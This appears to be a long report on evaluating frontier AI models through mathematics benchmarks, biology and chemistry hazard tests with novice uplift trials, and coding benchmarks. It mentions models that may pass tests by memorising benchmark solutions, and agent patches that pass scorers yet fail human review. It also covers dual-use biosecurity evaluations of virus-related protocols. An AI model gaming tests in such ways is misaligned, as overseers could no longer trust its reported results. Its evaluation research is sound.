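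OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. In early 2026 it held all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also held 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If any of these problems or solutions reached its training data, its models would have an advantage over competitors' models.

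Epoch AI kept some problems and solutions from OpenAI, which helps check whether OpenAI's access to the rest raised its model's scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems in the part open to OpenAI and 42% in the held-out part. On Tier 4, it solved 25% in the open part and 55% in the held-out part. Epoch AI did not find either difference statistically significant. This is some reassurance, but the held-out part of Tier 4 had only 20 problems, so the comparison would probably miss a modest advantage, though it could reveal wholesale memorisation.

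Very hard problems are hard to check because few people can solve them and each check may take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog lists 123 corrections and 5 deletions in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrections and 7 deletions in Tier 4.

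Errors on this scale change what older results mean. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, from October 2025, reported that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The June review left about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged. Faulty questions may therefore largely explain why the rest had gone unsolved. The match could also be a coincidence, because some of the faulty problems may have been solvable in their old form.

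When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. When the record on Tiers 1 to 3 was still 50%, FrontierMath's makers had expected the benchmark to last another year or two, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

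The scores at the start and end of that rise come from different versions of the test, so the correction accounts for some of the increase. If no model could get credit for any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect solver would have scored only 31 out of 50, or 62%, on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then mean that it had solved about 60% of the sound problems, which would put it much closer to Astra than it looks. The starting point would change little, because 5% of the old set is at most about 8% of the sound problems. Even with this adjustment, models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in 14 months.

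OpenAI's access to the problems can't explain Astra's score either. A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems. Even if all seven deleted problems were among those withheld from OpenAI, 13 withheld problems would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that OpenAI did not gain access to more problems when Epoch AI corrected the set.

### After the exam questions run out

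One response is to write still harder exam questions, but these are becoming scarce. Any problem with a known answer has already been solved by a person, and models have nearly caught up with the people who write such problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the standard benchmark as a set of plain-text tasks that are easy to mark, take experts several hours, and are done better by experts than by models. The newsletter recommends giving up at least one of these features. When the task involved pictures, for example, the best models scored only around 40% at matching the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture to the steps in its manual.

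Testers can also set mathematics problems that no human has solved. A model cannot have memorised the solution to such a problem, and solving one adds to human knowledge. However, the tester has no answer to compare with the model's.

A program can check answers to some problems that nobody knows how to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a collection of such problems, called Open Problems, which began with 14 in January 2026. One asks the model to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group $M_{23}$. Mathematicians have not found one, but a computer can quickly test any candidate.

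Few open problems have this form, because most need a proof of a general statement. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the object may not exist. The collection's makers estimate that 10 to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that two problems were removed in July because their checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

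### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and it has a small core program, the kernel, that checks them. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The proof writes the numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$ and notes that

$$(2a+1)+(2b+1)=2(a+b+1),$$

which is twice a whole number. In Lean, every step must follow from an axiom, a definition or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

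This is why a proof needs no answer key. The bare figure 4.76 contains no evidence that it is the right pH, so the scorer must already have the right answer. A formal proof contains all its own evidence, and the tester needs only an accurate statement of the claim. Nobody has to know beforehand how to prove it or even whether it is true, because the model can also earn the point by proving the claim false. (In rare cases a claim may be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, and then the task is impossible.)

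FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September 2026, uses this method. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, from forgotten puzzles to questions central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website of them, which listed 652 as open in August. He chose 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He says the choice is personal and subjective.

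Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet connection but can search offline copies of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A program called Comparator then checks the submission on a clean copy of Lean. It rejects proofs that assume the result as an extra axiom, redefine a term, or prove a statement that only resembles the conjecture.

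In a 2026 lecture about AI successes in mathematics, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much they spent or how much human experts helped. FrontierMath Erdős addresses this complaint by fixing its test conditions in advance, so readers know the number of attempts and the price of each.

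With a fixed budget, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem.

Astra also solved Erdős's problem 1 during the run, but at a cost of $405, so the solution did not count. The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. In the set {1, 2, 4}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that if $n$ whole numbers have this property, the largest of them, $N$, must be at least some fixed multiple of $2^n$. Astra disproved this. For any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there are such sets with

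$$N\le \varepsilon\, 2^n .$$

A score of 3% depends on the budget as well as the model. Astra solved more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varying software, getting 5 of the 68 right at least once at a total cost of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

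It also went out of date quickly as a guide to what AI can do. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's rules, so its results are not comparable with Astra's 3%. Later models may have seen the published proofs in training, in which case a fair comparison will have to leave those problems out.

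A model that finds a correct argument still scores zero if it can't write it in Lean. The proof may rest on well-known results that nobody has added to Lean's library, and then the model has to prove them in Lean as well. Epoch AI reported that when an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. Low scores on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore understate mathematical ability considerably, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge.

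### What still needs human experts

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement captures the question mathematicians meant to ask. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about "density", a word with several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and that a third version remains open. For FrontierMath Erdős, software translated the problems into Lean and Bloom reviewed the resulting statements, but Epoch AI warned at the launch that some errors might remain.

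A formal proof can also differ from the version that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, which would mean that mathematicians who study the paper are learning a different argument from the one the machine checked.

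Novelty is even harder to judge. The kernel checks only whether a proof's steps are valid, while establishing that the proof is new requires comparing it with everything other mathematicians have written. Even a complete literature search would not settle the question, because most new proofs combine known techniques, and it takes judgement to tell an important idea from a small adjustment. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with routine changes to known methods. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, and after a first look they think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, but they expect a proper opinion to take time.

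OpenAI's October release shows that a company can announce results before experts have had time to judge them. The company announced solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model, a success rate of roughly 9%. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of the solutions came with machine-checkable code and that OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. More manuscripts may contain errors than the three withdrawn in the first days, since many run to more than 100 pages and few people can have read them closely.

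First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has experts grade AI proofs by hand. Contributors take the problems from their own research and have solved them but not yet published the solutions. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven out of ten right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). For the third round, in October, thirty reviewers met for two days to grade five systems' anonymised solutions to ten new problems. The best system, which runs GPT-6 Astra inside extra software, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven (First Proof, 2026).

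The reviewers also assessed things that Lean cannot check, such as whether a solution gave adequate credit to earlier work. They judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions did, and a reader who trusted the other six could easily have taken a known idea for a new one. But this kind of marking is slow and partly subjective, and the organisers have to repeat it for every new system. A government institute with a few weeks to test a model before its release could run a Lean benchmark but would struggle to assemble thirty mathematicians.

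## Biology and chemistry tests, from exam questions to laboratory trials

Software can check a formal proof, but fully testing a laboratory procedure means carrying it out. That takes equipment, people and often weeks of work, so testers in biology and chemistry mostly rely on cheaper substitutes. These tests, in rising order of cost and realism, require a model to answer exam questions, find the fault in a failed experiment, write full instructions for an experiment, or use biological design software. In the most realistic tests, people work in a laboratory with a model, and testers measure what they manage to do.

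The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes results from every part of this range. It draws on two years of testing and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute describes trends without naming the models behind them and withholds details of hazardous tasks.

### Knowledge questions

WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is very inexpensive to run. It is a public set of four-option questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them.

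In the usual method, the model does not write an answer. The software shows it the question and the options, followed by the cue "Answer:", and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}} p_\theta(c\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the formatted question and $p_\theta(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to letter $c$. Scored this way, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests cannot refuse, which is convenient in a test of capability, but it also cannot work through a hard problem before answering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of tests on its own model, uses this method and notes that the benchmark does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

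Human experts scored 43.3% on these questions, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that all the leading models it tested scored significantly higher. With the same correction for guessing as for GPQA, the experts' score means that they knew only about a quarter of the answers. Many were probably answering outside their own specialities. A model that beats them has broader knowledge than a typical chemist, but it may still know less than specialists do about their own subjects.

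A high average can also hide weak areas. ChemBench has more than 2,700 questions on eight areas of chemistry, and 19 specialists provided its human baseline. OpenAI's o1, the best of 31 models, scored twice as high as the best specialist, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. But the models did badly on chemical safety and on questions that required spatial reasoning about molecules. They received molecules as names or strings of letters and numbers, and had trouble working out properties such as symmetry from the text.

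The UK AI Security Institute has two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The institute counts four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, so some of these people may have done little recent laboratory work.

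The best models first beat the biology baseline at the start of 2024. By 2025 they exceeded it by about 60%, and chemistry scores were catching up. These are relative figures. A score 60% above a baseline of 38% is

$$0.38\times 1.6\approx 0.61,$$

so the best models still missed nearly 40% of the available marks.

Some newer questions come from the records of real research projects. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems based on 117 papers and patents in medicinal chemistry. In one problem, the model receives the structures and early test results of compounds that block PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers study. It has to predict how strongly three related compounds will block the protein, how easily they will cross a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes will break them down. The scorer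 compares its predictions with the measurements the original chemists later made, and gives partial credit for near misses.

GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the credit overall. It earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). To produce that average, reconstructing molecules and explaining evidence must account for at least about two-thirds of the credit. Deciding which compound to make next is closer to a medicinal chemist's job, but it counts for relatively little of the overall score. OpenAI tested only its own models and acknowledges that their training data may have included the published sources.

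### DualChem and questions with two uses

Many chemistry safety tests measure how often a model refuses openly harmful requests. A careful attacker would instead ask for ordinary-looking help with one step at a time. DualChem, the benchmark Scale AI built with CAISSI, therefore uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Its 600 questions cover subjects including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Scale's research lead gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could produce a useful or a harmful material.

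Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. Accuracy was generally around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error at 67% is about 2 percentage points, so chance explains little of the gap between 50% and 67%. FedScoop reported no human baseline, so it is hard to tell whether 67% is close to a specialist's level or well below it.

Scale also compared the models' assessments of how serious each dual-use question was with those of experts, and found significant differences. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. This is not necessarily a failure, because dual-use questions have legitimate uses by definition, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. The researchers also expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found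 no such relationship, which is more troubling.

DualChem tests capability by measuring how accurately models answer, and safeguards by measuring how often they answer risky questions. Accuracy on a set of questions is at best indirect evidence of how much help a novice could get, though Scale also presents DualChem as a way to study this.

### Finding the fault in an experiment

Experiments often fail, and much of a scientist's practical skill is working out why. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this by asking them open-ended questions about common laboratory problems. A group of language models marks the answers, and the institute says that checking how well they mark remains a significant part of its research.

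Human experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every leading model the institute tested could. The best model scored a little over 80% on the biology questions, almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. Models' lead over people was larger in troubleshooting than in general biology, which is surprising if troubleshooting depends on experience at the bench. This may be because manuals and forums document the common ways for an experiment to fail.

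Written troubleshooting questions leave out the important step of noticing that something is wrong and picking out the relevant facts, because whoever wrote the question has already done it. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know whether the cause is contamination or healthy cell growth.

The institute's picture-based tests deal with only part of this problem, because someone has already chosen what to photograph. The model receives an image and a question worded as a novice might put it, for example about colonies in a petri dish or the reading on an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Until shortly before the institute's report, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025.

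### Writing a whole protocol

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Writing one is harder than answering a question because an error or omission at any stage can make the whole procedure fail. A model can write a protocol in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours.

The UK AI Security Institute uses language models to score protocols for sensitive biological procedures on a scale from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one component essential for success. The institute checked the scores by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. It first saw models produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

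The laboratory check makes this test much more convincing than most automatically marked ones, because it tests whether a protocol works, while a grader can reward one for looking complete. But the institute checked only selected protocols, and the results depend on who carries them out. An experienced biologist fills gaps in written instructions without noticing, so a protocol that works for a professional can fail for a beginner.

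In a separate study, the institute asked people without expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Some could use leading models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

It would be easy to read this as "4.7 times as many people succeeded", but odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Suppose 20% of the internet group had succeeded. Their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the odds of the group with models would be 4.7 × 0.25 ≈ 1.18, which corresponds to

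$$\frac{1.18}{1+1.18}\approx 54\%.$$

In that case about 2.7 times as many people would have succeeded. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 50% to 82%. The effect is large in either case, but it applies to what people can write.

### Agents that use design tools

AI agents can do some biological work entirely on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether agents can design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The agent has web search and bioinformatics software. It must identify the right DNA fragments, retrieve their sequences from online databases, put them in order and produce a text file with the finished design.

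The task has two versions. In the easier one, the institute gives the agent the database keys of the sequences it needs, which mainly tests whether it can query a database correctly. In the harder one, the agent must work out which fragments the design requires and how to get them. By late 2025, models could retrieve sequences from high-level instructions alone, but they still struggled to complete a design. For example, they would join the sequences in the wrong order.

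The institute estimates that help from AI might cut plasmid design from weeks to days, which would save a trained biologist time. Someone must still obtain the DNA, assemble it and get it into living cells, and the design task doesn't test whether they can.

### Trials with novices

Unlike the other tests, uplift studies include human participants. The cheaper ones are done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and tasks from several biology benchmarks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

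However, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so many participants must have asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Hands-on studies are much rarer. The UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not prove that the model caused the success, because more determined participants may both use the model more and work more carefully.

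*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. Its 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

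Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble plasmids, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type that gene therapies use and that is not known to cause disease. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no protocol and no training on the equipment. Participants also had to pick out the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

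The group with AI access could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

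The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, plasmid assembly and virus production. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant, with 79.7% succeeding with a model and 62.5% without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

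Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). On these data, access might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a benefit was more likely than not. This analysis deserves less weight than the outcome the researchers registered in advance, because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

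They also split the four tasks after the measuring exercise into 22 steps. More people in the group with models than in the other group reached each step, except the final step of plasmid assembly.

### Why high scores and a null trial can both be right

Language models beat experts on written questions but made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the work. One reason is that the trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks. They calculate that, with actual rates near 6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

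A bottleneck could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a novice needs both a sound plan and skilled hands, that a model raises the chance of having a sound plan from 40% to 90%, and that one novice in ten has the hands for the work. Completion would rise from

$$0.4\times 0.1=4\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.9\times 0.1=9\%.$$

The model would more than double the success rate, but in groups of this size we would expect about three completions without it and seven with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A benchmark would measure the large improvement in planning but not the bottleneck.

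The trial offers some evidence of such a bottleneck. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and sterile technique and judging cell health by eye are easier to learn from a video than from text. But physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because cell culture relies heavily on both of these skills, yet it was the task where success was much more common than the researchers had expected and where models seemed to help most.

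Novices also ask different questions from the experts who write benchmarks. They may not know the technical terms, notice when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up. In the trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although models were overtaking experts at reading laboratory images that summer. In the screen-based study by Zhang and colleagues, models often outperformed the novices who used them, which suggests the same difficulty. But in the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. That conflicts with the UK institute's internal finding and suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap.

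In plasmid assembly, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's. This fits the UK institute's finding that agents struggled to complete plasmid designs. The high scores came from tests of other abilities, so they don't contradict these plasmid results.

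The trial could overstate or understate the real danger. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants practise them separately, all of which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But the participants had only eight weeks, and the models lacked specialised biological tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

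The estimate also applies to models that companies have since replaced several times. If newer models make fewer sequence errors, the plasmid result could change quickly, while results limited by manual skill would probably change more slowly. No comparable laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 appears to have been published.

A newer trial used a comparable open model as the baseline. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer's uplift trial and a third-party evaluation found that its model did not make harmful activity larger in scale, more sophisticated or more accessible than the open model did. That may be reassuring about releasing one more model, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with an internet search.

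### Towards common rules for uplift studies

Official guidance on benchmarks does not cover most of these problems. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks notes that they are less effective when people are part of what is being tested, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported. On 24 November CAISSI released a companion for that case, the first public draft of SP 2400-801. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

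Common practices would help, because the existing studies measure such different things that their headline numbers cannot be ranked:

| Study | What participants did | Comparison group | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote a virus-recovery protocol | Internet only | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high (2.8–7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and did biology tasks on screen | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
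| Hong and colleagues | Did three linked laboratory tasks | Internet only | 0.79 times as likely to complete all three (0.24–2.62) |

**The choice of control group** determines what a study measures. Using an internet-only group measures what language models add to older tools, but this setup is becoming artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four people in their control group still reported occasional use of AI. Giving the control group an existing open model is closer to the choice a developer faces before a release, but small gains can then build up unnoticed. If each of five successive models makes people 1.2 times as successful as the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but the overall gain is a factor of $1.2^5\approx 2.5$.

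**The choice of participants** is just as important. Undergraduates paid by the hour are easy to recruit and compare, but they may not represent a motivated person with a year to spare, or a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. A study of beginners can't rule out that a model would have a large effect on either. Participants may also need more than four hours of general instruction to get the best from a model.

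Choosing which outcome to measure involves a trade-off between realism and information. Completing the whole procedure is the outcome closest to what a security official cares about, but it reveals little when hardly anyone finishes. Counting the steps people reach uses far more of the data. However, help with early steps may never lead to a finished product, so a study that reports only progress could exaggerate the danger. Researchers can record both and decide in advance which is the main result.

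Sample size then follows from the outcome. If 6.6% of a control group completes the procedure, a study that is to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.066\times 0.934+0.132\times 0.868)}{(0.132-0.066)^2}\approx 320$$

people in each group. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, in a trial that already took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to reach publication.

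## Programming tests, from bug fixes to day-long projects

A tester can check a program much more easily than a laboratory procedure, by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. Governments can therefore give models programming work fairly close to a professional's, from two-line repairs to projects that would take a person days. The difficulty is choosing the checks. Some reject good code, and a program can pass every check and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

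### One bug in Django

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of this kind, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 popular software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. OpenAI selected the problems from an older academic benchmark, and CAISI uses 489 of them.

One of the problems comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. The model receives Django's full code repository as it stood before the repair, and the issue, or bug report, that a user filed. The user had noticed that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break, although its rules allowed only letters, digits and a few symbols. The cause was a dollar sign at the end of the pattern that Django checked usernames against. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of a text, but also the point just before a final line break.

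Working as an agent, the model searches the repository for the pattern and finds it twice in the same file, once for unaccented letters only and once for all alphabets. It replaces each dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text. It produces a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and their replacements. This problem is easy because the patch changes only two lines and the issue includes a suggested fix.

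The scorer then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen, which Django's developers wrote for their own repair. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass on the patched code. Here they submit a username ending in a line break and require Django to reject it. Other tests passed before the repair and must still pass, so a model can't solve the problem by rejecting every username.

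A patch usually earns the point only if it passes all these tests, so a model that repaired one pattern but overlooked the other would get nothing. CAISI probably scored the benchmark this way too, although its July report describes a more generous rule, the share of relevant tests that the changed code passes. Its May report called the scores the share of tasks solved, and models in both reports have the same scores. CAISI also left another programming test out of a cost comparison because that test's scoring was continuous, but kept SWE-bench Verified in.

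### Tests that reject correct code

A hidden test may require something that isn't in the issue. If Django's developers had also reworded the error message and their test compared the wording, a model that fixed the pattern correctly would still fail.

OpenAI found many faults of this kind in its audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, released on 23 February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

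The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still enough to undermine the highest scores. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the maximum score on CAISI's version would be about

$$\frac{500-82}{489}\approx 85\%,$$

even if all 11 problems that CAISI leaves out were faulty ones. Yet Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6% in July. With all-or-nothing scoring, it must have passed around 20 or more problems whose tests reject some correct solutions. A model can do that by happening to choose the same details as the original developers, or by remembering their published repair. Near the top of the scale, a few extra points may therefore have little to do with programming skill.

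The tests can also be too lenient. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 agent-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's scorer. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written reference patches. METR adjusted for that strictness and still found the agents' acceptance rate about 24 percentage points below their pass rate, according to AI Founders' *Your Coding Agent Is 70% Done and 26% Finished* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

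Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder and cleaner replacement. Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The public tasks come from projects whose licences make AI companies likely to keep the code out of their training data. Experts rewrote unclear issues as a problem statement with a list of requirements. A solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks, when most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On private code from start-ups, GPT-5 solved 14.9% and Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%.

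Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of those low scores. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well in July 2026 and judged about 30% of its tasks broken, some because their instructions were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI then withdrew its support for the benchmark. Incomplete instructions, like overly narrow tests, make the model guess what the scorer will check.

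OpenAI, which audited SWE-bench Verified, had something to gain from discrediting it, because GPT-5.5 came behind two Anthropic models on the test in CAISI's July results. But Epoch AI also rated the test "Flawed" in September.

CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in its May and July evaluations, both after the first audit, and has given little explanation. In May it noted that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, which protects a comparison of American and Chinese models from suspicion of cherry-picking. Keeping an old benchmark also makes it easier to compare new models with old ones. But the tests are still faulty, and a footnote about the audit would have helped readers.

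Tests made of bug fixes cover only part of a programmer's work, even if they are marked perfectly. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents, focusing on the third in which the user sent at least three messages. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro but account for less than half of the users' messages in those sessions. The other messages included questions about the code, planning, review and tidying up, and people switched between these within a session. The researchers work for JetBrains, which sells programming tools. They also split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into several requests each, which roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change how many tasks the agent solved.

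### PortBench, a secret test of translation

In PortBench, CAISI's secret benchmark, the model rewrites a command-line tool (a program that people operate by typing instructions) in another programming language. CAISI promised a detailed description in May but does not appear to have published one, so the following example is invented. The model might have to rewrite a Python tool that counts the words in a file in Rust. The hidden tests might run the new version on an ordinary file, an empty file, a file in Arabic and a file that doesn't exist.

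This kind of task avoids the main fault of SWE-bench Verified, whose tests can check for things the instructions left out. Here the tests compare the model's version with the original tool. The original defines the correct output in every case, including unusual ones, and the model can read its code. The drawback is that somebody has already decided what the program should do, which is a large part of the work in real projects.

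The results are percentages, with standard errors where CAISI gave them. Those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini come from the May evaluation, and the rest come from the July one.

| Model | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
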